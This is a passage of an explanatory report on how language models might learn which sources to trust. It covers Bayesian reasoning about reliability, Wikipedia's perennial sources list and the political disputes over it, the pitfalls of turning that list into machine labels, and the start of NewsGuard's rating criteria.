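# Teaching language models which sources to trust

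## What source reliability is and where a model can learn it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, mostly copied from the public web. These documents vary widely in accuracy. Source reliability is how much a claim deserves belief because of who made it. Jurors and encyclopedia editors have always had to judge this, and developers of language models now have to as well, because people ask the models questions they once took to a library or a search engine.

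Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in many passages and they slightly adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) when it is wrong. Ordinarily, the model receives both encyclopedia articles and anonymous forum posts as plain text, usually with no note of the source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that people adjust their reading to the source, while language models "process all content as equivalent samples". In their example, pretraining treats web biographies of Apple's Tim Cook the same way as a meme announcing that "Tim doesn't cook anymore".

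A model can still pick up some sense of which sources are good if the text carries a mark of its origin. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed this in an artificial setting. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them, along with statements linking aliases to people. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the questions and answers and the other only for statements that didn't. When the researchers then trained the model on new statements without any questions, it absorbed those with the trustworthy tag more fully. The effect was small, though it grew with model size. But "trustworthy" here meant only "in agreement with the rest of the training data",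 a test that a falsehood would also pass on the real web if enough sites repeated it.

Post-training is the stage after a model's main training on datasets, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as refinement for specific tasks. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A classifier is a model that sorts or scores things. Developers use a quality classifier to score web documents and keep only the better ones for training.

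Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, point out that older retrieval systems typically drew on small vetted databases, whereas an assistant that browses the web has to work with whatever it finds. Shortly after Google launched AI Overviews, which summarise search results, the feature told people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently because it treated Reddit jokes and articles from the satirical paper *The Onion* as fact.

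### Reliability as a probability

A source's reliability is how likely its claims about a given kind of subject are to be true. A reliability label records a judgement of that likelihood in a form that a training or search system can read.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how useful such a label is. Suppose a claim has a 0.30 probability of being true before anyone vouches for it, and a source is right 90% of the time, meaning it asserts 90% of the true claims it considers and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 are true and 700 are false. The source asserts 270 of the true ones and 70 of the false ones, so 270 of its 340 assertions are true, which raises the claim's probability to about 0.79. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *r* is how often the source is right, the new probability is *pr* / (*pr*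 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

| How often the source is right | True claims it asserts (of 300) | False claims it asserts (of 700) | Probability that an asserted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 70 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 180 | 280 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 150 | 350 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 30 | 630 | 0.05 |

A source that is right 60% of the time barely moves the claim, to 0.39, and a coin-flipper leaves it where it was. A source that is nearly always wrong is quite informative, since its word is a good reason to believe the opposite. (Language models do not reliably follow this logic: in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), which uses Bayes' rule as its yardstick, two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt declared the predictor right 0% of the time.)

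The phrase "whichever way the truth lies" matters because reliability also depends on how a source treats false claims. Suppose a gossip site asserts 90% of true rumours and half of false ones. Its report raises the probability of the same claim only to 0.44, and someone who checked only the true stories it had broken would never notice how often it asserts false ones.

The starting probability matters just as much. If the claim begins at 0.01, the 90% source raises it only to about 0.08. David Hume made the same point in *Of Miracles*, citing a Roman saying that some stories would be unbelievable even from Cato, a man of great authority. A label is therefore safer if it records how often the source is right and leaves the model to estimate each claim's starting probability.

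People easily confuse reliability with other properties of an outlet, especially its political leaning. Ahdritz and Kleiman count a source as trustworthy if readers can expect its factual claims to be consistently accurate, and they add that such a source may still have an ideological bias or cover events selectively. For example, a newspaper can report only stories that embarrass one party and still report each of them accurately.

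Popularity is also distinct from reliability. For *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) chose 132 news sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability, and they easily found enough popular unreliable sites and obscure reliable ones. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), an artificial internet for testing models, sets how often each site publishes independently of how credible it is, so a model cannot score well by trusting whichever site has the most articles.

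Polished style is easy to fake. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write test documents imitating publications that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the anonymous forum 4chan, and found the imitations convincing. When they switched to pairs of real news articles, one reliable and one not, models generally did worse, perhaps because the articles in each pair read so much alike.

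Openness about ownership is more useful because it lets readers look for conflicts of interest, and Hume counts a personal stake in a claim as a reason to suspect the witness making it. But disclosure only makes a source easier to check. A company newsletter is open about who owns it, and someone still has to check whether it is reliable.

A rating is also only a measurement of reliability, and it can be disputed. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' trust in outlets with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site, but treats those scores as one contested, English-centred professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a composite of several rating systems and were reassured that the systems broadly agree. That agreement is some evidence of a common signal, but raters who share a blind spot would also agree.

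### What a single rating should cover

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) explains that communication researchers distinguish the credibility of a source from the credibility of a message. Designers of a rating system have to choose a level on the range from source to message. They can rate whole outlets, each outlet by subject, single articles or single claims.

Rating whole outlets takes little work because one judgement covers every article on a web domain, including future ones. But the rating averages over topics on which the outlet may be more or less reliable. A site might be right 95% of the time about sport and 60% about health, and publish four sports stories for every health story. Its overall figure would then be 88%. A model that applied that figure to a health claim to which it had assigned a probability of 0.30 would raise the probability to 0.76, although the site's record on health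 justifies only 0.39. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), crediting Ashkinaze and colleagues, describes this dependence on the claim as a core limitation of global source ratings.

Rating a source separately on each subject fixes this but leaves less evidence for each rating. If fact-checkers have verified 100 claims from an outlet and found 90 correct, the standard error on that 90% is 3 percentage points. If the same 100 claims are spread evenly over ten subjects, the standard error for each subject is about 9.5 points, which is too large to tell a very good source from a middling one.

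Rating individual articles catches careless reports in otherwise careful newspapers, but a person or a classifier has to read each article, and a classifier may end up judging the writing style rather than the reliability. Readers ultimately want to know whether the claim itself is true, but checking each claim is slow and expensive. Once a claim has been checked, the reliability of its source hardly matters, so outlet ratings remain useful for the claims that nobody has checked.

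### Relying on other people's word

Philosophers call learning from what other people tell us testimony, and they disagree about what justifies believing it. Hume held that we trust witnesses only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls his successors reductionists. They hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. Otherwise, they argue, someone could be justified in believing a random blogger just because they had no reason to doubt him. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have grounds for doubt. They give the example of a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel and seems justified in following them.

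For a system reading the open web, the blogger is a much closer analogy than the helpful stranger, which favours asking for positive reasons to trust a source. But non-reductionists have a good reply, at least to those who want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. To confirm that Alice tells the truth, I may need Bill's word, and then Carly's to confirm Bill's. A reliability label is itself a rater's testimony, so somebody has to check the rater against something other than more ratings. The encyclopedia also relates an objection by Elizabeth Fricker that bears on the choice of unit. She argues that testimony is not uniform. Your friends are probably excellent authorities on the music they like and worse ones on politics.

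*Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (Rini, 2017) argues that favouring the testimony of people who share one's party is not always an intellectual vice. Rini reasons that when I learn someone shares my party, I learn that she tends to get questions of value right, as I see them, and that she is a better judge of which facts matter politically. Neil Levy adds that a sensible listener looks for goodwill as well as competence, and that people who share my values are less likely to exploit me. Alex Worsnip raises what seems a serious objection to this partisan reasoning, that someone may judge very well which facts would be important if true but have no special skill at telling which are true. Levy answers that many factual questions are hard to separate from values, so one may reasonably expect an opponent's commitments to distort his reading of the evidence.

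Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, grants that shared party is some evidence of reliability but argues that people give it far too much weight. On a technical question, expertise should usually count for more than goodwill. He also notes that an expert who addresses the whole public cannot deceive the other party without deceiving her own. His examples are mostly American conservatives, which he says may be a historical accident. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, disputes the premise that party reflects values. People often adopt a party first and its values later, and in that case deferring to co-partisans means taking on their values too.

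Even if Rini and Levy are right about individuals, their argument does not apply to labels that everyone shares, because goodwill is always towards particular people and an assistant answers people of every party. A developer could give each user labels that match their politics, but on questions of fact that would be open to Worsnip's objection.

### Where reliability can enter a system

Developers can act on reliability before training by choosing which documents to keep. For example, a quality classifier selected the documents in DCLM, a widely used training collection, from a larger web collection. Such a classifier may favor accurate pages or pages that only seem accurate, depending on the examples its makers gave it. Filtering also prevents the model from learning anything from the discarded pages, including that they were unreliable.

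Developers can instead keep a document and attach information to it. In a method called metadata conditioning, Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain at its start for the first 90% of pretraining. They then trained on plain text for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without the domains. A domain name is not a reliability label, but the model can learn to associate it with a reputation.

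A model can also learn source reliability during post-training, when developers can reward answers that rely on better sources. Post-training can also change a model's use of sources by accident. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made an 8-billion-parameter fact-checking model rely more on source labels in its verdicts, even though the labels were not part of the reward.

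The last opportunity comes when the model searches. A search system can multiply each document's score by a source weight, a number that raises or lowers the document's rank according to where it came from. The model can then consider the source as it reads, but developers can't assume it will do this well. Ahdritz and Kleiman found models that could name the better source when asked but still repeated what the worse one said. Source labels are easier to correct at this stage than anything done in training, because developers can fix a mistaken label by editing a table, without retraining the model.

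### What would count as success

The model should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Calibration isn't enough, because a model that gave a probability of 0.30 to each of the 1,000 claims above would be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything from any source. The model should also change its probabilities more in response to good sources than to bad ones, which Ashkinaze and colleagues call source discernment.

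They propose two further standards: a model should change its belief more when a claim brings it closer to the truth, and it should not abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. In their survey, 299 American users of language models endorsed all three standards. The last one needs some care because it relies on hindsight. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a source that is 90% reliable then contradicts it, the model should lower that probability to 0.14, which fails the standard even though the reasoning is sound.

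The other half of the aim is freedom from partisan bias, meaning a difference in ratings between left-leaning and right-leaning sources that their accuracy does not explain. Average ratings alone cannot show whether this bias exists, so any test needs data on accuracy as well as leaning. Biased labels can do a lot of damage even when they are right on average. Suppose the outlets on both sides are right 80% of the time, but a set of labels rates one side at 90% and the other at 70%, which leaves the average correct. A model using those labels would put the claim that began at 0.30 at 0.79 when one side asserts it and at 0.50 when the other does. The correct figure is 0.63 in both cases.

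## How Wikipedia rates sources and where its ratings are disputed

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have to support what they write with published sources, so they often argue about which sources are good enough. Since 2018, editors of the English edition have kept a public summary of the recurring arguments, known as the perennial sources list. The list is an attractive starting point for anyone who needs reliability labels, because it is free and anyone can look up the discussion behind a rating. But editors wrote it for each other, to avoid repeating arguments, and many American conservatives regard it as a blacklist.

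### From a complaint to a rating

Under Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, articles should use independent, published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Editors decide which outlets qualify. When they disagree, any of them can start a thread on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page. If a source is important or comes up repeatedly, an editor can open a request for comment, a formal discussion that invites the wider community. Participants usually choose one of four ratings (generally reliable, unclear or dependent on context, generally unreliable, or deprecated) and give their reasons.

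An editor then closes the discussion by writing up what the community decided. Wikipedia advises closers to set aside their own opinions and weigh each argument by its strength in light of existing policy. The number of people on each side matters but does not decide the outcome. Under Wikipedia's rules on consensus, "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight, so one documented fabrication ought to outweigh a dozen complaints about an outlet's politics. Closers have no scale for measuring an argument's strength, so they have to use their judgement, sometimes on discussions that run to tens of thousands of words. Anyone who wants to overturn the result of a formal request normally has to open a new one.

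A source generally qualifies for Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, after one formal request for comment or two significant discussions. A noticeboard thread with the source's name in its heading counts as significant if only two editors comment on the source's reliability, even once each. In principle, a rating based on two short exchanges between two people can carry the same coloured icon as one based on months of argument among more than a hundred.

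| Category | What editors concluded | What it means for someone adding a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable (green) | The source is reliable in most cases within its areas of expertise | Normal use, with more care over opinion pieces and exceptional claims |
| No consensus, unclear or additional considerations (yellow) | Editors could not agree, or agreed that the source is reliable only in some circumstances | Judge each use separately |
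| Generally unreliable (red) | The source is questionable in most cases | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person |
| Deprecated | After a formal request for comment, editors agreed that they should generally not cite it | Software may show a warning, which the editor can dismiss |
| Blacklisted | People have persistently abused links to it, usually for spam | Software blocks the link unless someone has approved an exception |

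Editors can still cite a deprecated source in some cases, such as for uncontroversial facts about the source itself. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, registered users who cite one may see a warning, and software may automatically undo the edit if the editor has no account. Blacklisting is separate and mainly a defence against spam. Some sites, such as Breitbart News, are both deprecated and blacklisted, but a developer who treats blacklisting as the lowest reliability rating is confusing how often people spam a site's links with how often its claims are true.

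Both measures are rare. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) counted 36 deprecated and 18 blacklisted domains among the 356 web domains on the list in September 2021. The measures also seem to work, since the same study found that the median lifespan of a citation on English Wikipedia fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source.

Officially, Wikipedia's list of source ratings is an information page with no standing as policy. According to its introduction, readers should trust the written summaries over the icons, and the linked discussions over both. A green icon does not mean a source is reliable for every claim, and editors are not supposed to remove a red source on sight. Even a social media post can support a routine fact about its author. A source's absence from the list does not indicate whether it is reliable, since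 some sources are so plainly good or bad that nobody ever needed to discuss them.

### How five disputes went

The first source that editors deprecated was the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, in February 2017. Supporters of a general prohibition cited poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025), a post on a blog about the encyclopedia, describes some of the stories behind the case, including a false report that a Nigerian hotel was selling human meat and a false claim about Melania Trump for which the *Mail* later paid about $3 million. If a paper makes up quotes, even its interviews are unsafe to use, and an editor recalled in a 2023 thread on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that allegations of invented quotations had persuaded people to go further than "generally unreliable".

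Opponents replied that the *Mail* was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The decision generally prohibited using the paper as a reference, whatever the subject or date, except for facts about the *Mail* itself. *The Times* complained in an editorial that Wikipedia's editors seemed to care less about accuracy than about the *Mail*'s opinions. Wikipedia's editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018 and deprecated the *Mail*'s sister paper, the *Mail on Sunday*, in 2020. The evidence of carelessness was strong, but it consisted of examples, which don't show how often a paper that publishes hundreds of stories a day gets things wrong.

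Editors rate Fox News, the conservative American broadcaster, differently by subject. In 2010, in their first major discussion of it, they judged it politically biased but generally reliable, and much of the later debate was about keeping bias and reliability separate. In July 2020 they withdrew the "generally reliable" rating for science and politics. They cited coverage that played down the COVID-19 pandemic, allegations that Fox had spread misinformation about climate change, and its reports of supposed "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. Some participants argued that a small but regular number of errors and retractions is normal even for a reliable outlet. After a 2022 discussion, editors rated Fox "marginally reliable" for science and politics, which ruled it out as a source for exceptional claims. By June 2024 they had lowered that rating to "generally unreliable". A developer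 who copied the list in 2019, 2022 and 2024 would therefore have three different labels for Fox's political coverage. The local stations that Fox owns are exempt from these ratings.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and tracks extremist groups. It had a green rating, although its old entry noted that some editors thought it biased on Israel and Palestine. Early in 2024 an editor asked in a noticeboard thread whether it was time to re-evaluate the ADL. On 7 April another editor opened formal requests for comment on the reliable sources noticeboard. This editor expected that the answers might differ by subject and posted a separate question for each, which made a split rating possible.

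Critics pointed out that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) had begun to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and that its own staff had objected to statements by its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt. They also argued that it used too broad a definition of antisemitism. Its defenders thought it reliable in every context. About 120 editors took part in the discussion, and The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* reports that it ran to more than 650 comments and nearly 67,000 words.

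In June the closers found the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism. One wrote that the ADL had published enough misinformation about the conflict, without retracting it, to damage its reputation for accuracy on that subject. The closers judged that editors could "roughly" treat the ADL as reliable on antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism, a finding The Wikipedian describes as unclear. The ADL kept its "generally reliable" rating on American hate groups and extremism. The closers also accepted its hate symbol database as a source for a symbol's existence and simple facts about it, but not for the symbol's history.

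The vote count was also disputed. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that an overwhelming majority had voted the ADL unreliable on antisemitism in general, but The Wikipedian cites a survey of the editors, taken partway through the vote, in which slightly more than half leaned towards some form of reliability. More than 40 Jewish organisations protested against the outcome. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in such decisions.

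This is the hardest of the five cases to judge, because part of the argument was about definitions. Whether counting a particular protest as antisemitic is an error depends on the definition of antisemitism, which no fact-checker can settle. The decision is better supported where it relies on the charge of unretracted misinformation, which fact-checkers can assess.

The *New York Post* is a right-leaning tabloid. Editors rated it generally unreliable because of weak fact-checking and corrections and some outright fabrication, though they consider it more reliable before its change of ownership in 1976. They later gave its entertainment coverage a better rating, marginally reliable. Editors have also proposed an exception for its reporting on transit and real estate in New York, but the list still puts everything except entertainment in the unreliable category. There is some logic to the proposal,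 since a city tabloid may be the only outlet that sends a reporter to a meeting about a subway station, and political slant is less likely to affect that kind of story. But each exception needs its own evidence, which is hard to find because few people check a paper's stories about subjects like office leases.

In a 2019 request for comment, Wikipedia editors rated Anadolu Agency, which the Turkish state runs, separately by subject. They reached no consensus on its general coverage, because established news organisations are normally reliable for statements of fact but people often describe Anadolu as a government mouthpiece. They rated it generally unreliable for controversial subjects and international politics. Both ratings were unchanged in 2024. State ownership alone does not determine a rating, since Al Jazeera belongs to the Qatari state and is rated generally reliable, although some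 editors consider it, and its Arabic service in particular, partisan on the Arab–Israeli conflict.

### The charge that the list disfavours the right

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001 and left the following year, is the list's best-known critic. In the autumn of 2025 he published nine theses on reforming the site. In the third, *Abolish source blacklists*, he argues that editors deny the list is policy but enforce it as though it were. He contrasts the green ratings of *The New York Times*, CNN, *The Nation* and *Mother Jones* with the deprecation of Breitbart, the *Daily Caller* and *The Epoch Times*. He says that facts reported only by disfavoured outlets stay out of the encyclopedia until mainstream outlets report them too. His examples include Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He adds that conservative editors have left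 in disgust, which would tilt future discussions further against conservative outlets.

Sanger wants Wikipedia to drop its list of source ratings, cite a far wider range of sources and name the source of any controversial view. Naming the source works well for opinions, because readers can see whose opinion it is. It works less well for factual claims, because readers who learn which website made a claim still have to know whether that website is reliable. A developer who followed Sanger's advice would in effect have no labels and would rely on the model's own judgement.

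Sanger's examples also have the same weakness as the case against the *Mail*. He lists stories that the disfavoured outlets got right, but as with the gossip site, a few true scoops do not show how often an outlet is wrong. The Wikipedian's list of their failures does not show this either. It includes Breitbart's deceptively edited video of the Georgia official Shirley Sherrod and the *Daily Caller*'s promotion of a fake nude photograph of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

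The only count of the list's political lean comes from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative press-monitoring group that Wikipedia's editors have deprecated as a source. In February 2025, the MRC took political ratings of news outlets from AllSides, a media-bias rating company, and looked up each outlet's status on Wikipedia's list. It reported that no outlet in the "Lean Right" or "Right" groups was rated "generally reliable", according to a passage quoted by AllSides. The report also said that Wikipedia blocks just 16% of liberal sites, according to the Washington Examiner.

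The count of zero depends heavily on which outlets are classed as right-leaning. The Wikipedian lists many green publications it considers right-leaning, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Economist*, *Reason* and the British *Times* and *Telegraph*. In *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (2024), Ashley Rindsberg, a sharp critic of the list, counts two American ones, the *Journal* and the defunct *Weekly Standard*. The MRC's headline therefore overstates the case, but by any of these counts few outlets on the American right are green, and The Wikipedian concedes that the complaint is not entirely baseless.

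Some left-leaning sources have also received poor ratings. Editors deprecated Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, in 2018. On the perennial sources list, they compare that decision to the one on the *Daily Mail*, since editors may cite the site for its opinions but not for facts. They have also deprecated *The Grayzone* and *MintPress News*, rated *Daily Kos* and *AlterNet* generally unreliable, and failed to agree on Salon. These cases rule out the simplest version of the charge, that left-wing outlets escape poor ratings, but editors could still be holding right-wing outlets to a higher standard.

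The Wikipedian argues that the imbalance exists because conservative media in the United States concentrate on commentary and have never committed to reporting to the same degree. By this reasoning, a fair judge of accuracy would produce a lopsided list. This explanation may well be right, but nobody in this exchange has tested whether equally accurate outlets get equal ratings. The MRC compared ratings with outlets' politics and did not measure accuracy, and The Wikipedian relies on examples.

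Rindsberg compares two tabloids that cover the same city. The right-leaning *New York Post* is rated red, while the left-leaning *New York Daily News* is rated green. He also objects that two Chinese state outlets, *China Daily* and Xinhua, are rated yellow when most conservative American outlets are rated red. That objection is weaker than it looks, because editors have deprecated other state outlets, including China Global Television Network and Russia's RT. The tabloid comparison raises a good question, and answering it would require someone to check a sample of stories from each paper.

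*Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) measured which sources Wikipedia cites, rather than how it rates them. It matched the web domains in citations to a political score based on each outlet's Facebook audience, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), and to factual ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. About 3 million citations, 10.4% of the total, had both. According to PsyPost's *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning*, the average political score for news citations was −0.51, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the liberal end.

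Sources' political leaning did not line up neatly with their reliability, as one would expect if editors leaned left only because left-leaning outlets were more accurate. PsyPost reports that sources rated "High" tended to lean liberal and those rated "Very High" conservative, while "Mixed" sources leaned liberal and "Low" and "Very Low" ones conservative. This is some evidence of a lean that accuracy does not explain. But we can infer little about the list from this, because editors choose among the outlets that exist on their topics and were citing newspapers for years before the list existed.

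Wales has defended the editors throughout. He said the *Daily Mail* had mastered clickbait and ran stories that were simply untrue. In October 2025 he also defended the list. *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC* (Olohan, 2025), a hostile account on the MRC's own website, reports that he admitted Wikipedia relies on legacy media and played down the idea of a blacklist. Both sides seem to agree that Wikipedia relies on older newspapers and broadcasters, but they disagree about whether those outlets have earned it.

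### Pressure from Congress and the ban on Sanger

The dispute has reached Congress. In August 2025 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chairs one of its subcommittees, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation's chief executive to demand information. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) treats the letter as an attempt to unmask volunteers and argues that the Constitution gives Congress no power to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. In October Senator Ted Cruz also wrote to the foundation, alleging left-wing bias and objecting to the source ratings.

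Letters like these are a problem for anyone who wants to use the ratings, whether or not the complaints are justified. If editors gave in, the list would partly reflect what a congressional majority wanted, but resisting the pressure might make them slower to correct a rating that really was unfair.

On 22 June 2026, the Wikipedia community banned Sanger from editing. He had proposed a group of editors called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity and promoted it to his roughly 90,000 followers on X. Wikipedia forbids canvassing, which means recruiting sympathetic people to sway a discussion. Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) report in *An exclusive club* that the closing administrator found a clear consensus that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia constructively. Many editors also feared that he was calling for people to expose the identities of anonymous editors.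 Milder penalties, such as barring him from certain topics, had some support but no consensus.

The procedure also caused an argument. One administrator imposed the ban, and a second had to reinstate it ten hours later, after the discussion had run for the required time. In the comments under the report by Bri and colleagues, the editor Randy Kryn argued that a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough, and that editors were punishing Sanger for what they imagined he might do. Another editor, Thebiguglyalien, had voted for the ban because he thought Sanger's threats to individual editors were credible. This worry followed plans that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had drawn up in early 2025 to identify editors it accused of abusing their position.

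DT Next's *Editing ban* quotes Sanger's protest that there had been "no due process, no prosecutor, no dispassionate judge, no jury". A Wikipedia press officer answered that the policies apply to everyone. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, Sanger (2026) blames a small clique of anonymous administrators. Dariusz Jemielniak, a scholar at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, points out in the center's *A Wikipedia Founder Is Barred From Editing Articles on the Site* (2026) that Sanger has long opposed anonymity for people who hold power on the site.

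The closer did not cite Sanger's opinion of the list as one of the grounds, and Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* notes that his draft project broke no rule in itself. Wikipedia also seems to need a ban on canvassing. The ADL discussion was very large and drew about 120 editors. If one person could send even 1% of 90,000 followers, or 900 people, to such a discussion, whoever had the biggest audience would decide the ratings. But a rule that keeps newcomers from arriving in large groups also preserves any political imbalance among existing editors.

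There are signs of such an imbalance. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson describes how editors sympathetic to fringe theories and to conservatism grew discontented and left as Wikipedia's rules on sources hardened. AllSides' *Is Wikipedia Biased?* cites one study in which left-wing editors were more active and partisan, and another in which conservative editors were six times as likely to receive sanctions. The gap in sanctions could reflect unfair enforcement or a difference in behaviour, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. In either case, the people who rate sources are self-selected, so they aren't a representative sample of any wider group.

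### What goes wrong when the list becomes machine labels

Researchers already use the list as labels, but it covers few sources. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) worked with 1,156 perennial sources, far fewer than the millions of domains in a pretraining collection. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying the site's neutrality, cites a finding that only 23% of English Wikipedia's articles use any listed source.

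Source reliability lists are less developed in other language editions of Wikipedia. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found them in twelve editions, and editors were actively maintaining six of the lists. The Persian list had 14 sources, and the French one gave no explicit reliability labels.

Wikipedia's editors list the sources they have argued over, so the list includes many tabloids and partisan websites but few of the specialist journals that nobody has doubted. A system that treats every unlisted source as suspect will therefore penalise many of the best ones. A classifier trained on the list learns mostly from borderline cases and may do poorly on ordinary ones.

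Borderline cases may also explain why the list and Media Bias/Fact Check agree so little. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* found that only 272 of the 1,156 sources had ratings from both, and that the two sets of ratings were only weakly aligned. The researchers also tried to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings with the same kind of model they had used for Wikipedia's. Only 32% of the sources the model marked as low-credibility had low ratings, and the model missed 45% of those that did. These results are at odds with the broad agreement among rating systems that reassured Ashkinaze and colleagues. But the sources rated by both are outlets that people argue about, and one would expect raters to differ most on those.

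Ratings can also become outdated. An entry counts as stale when the noticeboard has not discussed the source for four calendar years, though editors should normally assume that the old status still holds. In 2024 the entry for Antiwar.com, rated generally unreliable, rested on four discussions, the latest from 2011. Outlets can change too, and the technology site CNET has three ratings: reliable before October 2020, no consensus for the two years after a change of owner, and unreliable from November 2022, when it had begun to publish error-filled articles generated by AI. A single label for the whole domain would apply equally to those articles and to a careful product review from 2015.

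Another problem is circularity, because editors assess a source partly by whether other reliable sources cite it. That was one reason for accepting the website Science-Based Medicine, and supporters of AllSides argued for it on the same grounds. The shortcut is sensible, since professional journalists have reason to avoid bad sources. But an outlet well connected to the mainstream press will find it easier to be rated reliable, and if the whole mainstream press makes the same mistake, the procedure won't catch it. A developer who combines Wikipedia's rating with, say, how often big newspapers cite an outlet will count some of the same evidence twice.

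Professional raters offer only a limited outside check on the list, because Wikipedia's editors rate them too. They consider Media Bias/Fact Check generally unreliable, have agreed not to use Ad Fontes Media's ratings in articles, and are divided over AllSides.

The most avoidable damage happens in conversion. The ADL's entry shows how easily it happens, because journalists made the mistake before any software did. JTA grouped the organisation with the *National Enquirer* and Newsmax, both of which are deprecated, though the ADL is not. A careless script would take the domain and the worst icon and produce this:

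| Domain | Label |
|---|---|
| adl.org | Generally unreliable |

Suppose a developer has checked a sample of claims and found that green sources are right 90% of the time and red ones 60%. The ADL reports that a certain American group is neo-Nazi, and the model had given that a probability of 0.30. Under the careless label the probability rises only to 0.39. Under the rating that editors actually gave the ADL on American extremism, it rises to 0.79. A better conversion keeps the subjects apart and carries the conditions along:

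| Subject of the claim | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including antisemitism connected with it | Generally unreliable | Usable for uncontroversial facts about the ADL itself |
| Antisemitism not involving Israel or Zionism | Roughly reliable, with reservations | Attribute to the ADL any description of a person or group as antisemitic |
| Hate groups and extremism in the United States | Generally reliable | Attribute labels applied to people and groups |
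| Hate symbols database | Reliable for a symbol's existence and simple facts | Do not rely on it for a symbol's history |

Each row should also store the decision date (June 2024), the approximate number of participants (120), a link to the discussion and a review date. A system can use the number of participants to put more confidence in this entry than in one based on two short threads. Anyone who objects to the rating can follow the link to read the reasons for it.

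The better table is harder to use because each claim has to be matched to a row. A report on an attack at an American synagogue during a war in Gaza, for example, could plausibly fall under any of the first three. When the subject is unclear, it is probably safest to give the ADL's word little weight for or against the claim and look for a second source.

The developer also needs a basis for the 90% and 60% figures. Wikipedia's editors have never assigned probabilities to their categories, so the developer can only estimate them by checking a sample of claims from the sources in each category.

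## How professional raters and fact-checkers score outlets

Several professional raters publish a score or certificate for each news outlet they assess. Most scores are weighted totals of different things, such as published falsehoods, missing bylines and political slant. None is a probability that a claim is true, although a score looks closer to what a developer needs than Wikipedia's coloured icons. Fact-checkers judge single claims, and some raters use their verdicts to score outlets.

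### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard is an American company that sells ratings to advertisers, search engines and AI companies. Its analysts judge each site on nine criteria, and the site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, gives these weights:

| What the site has to do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
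| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
| Correct errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handle the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Label advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Name the people in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Name its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

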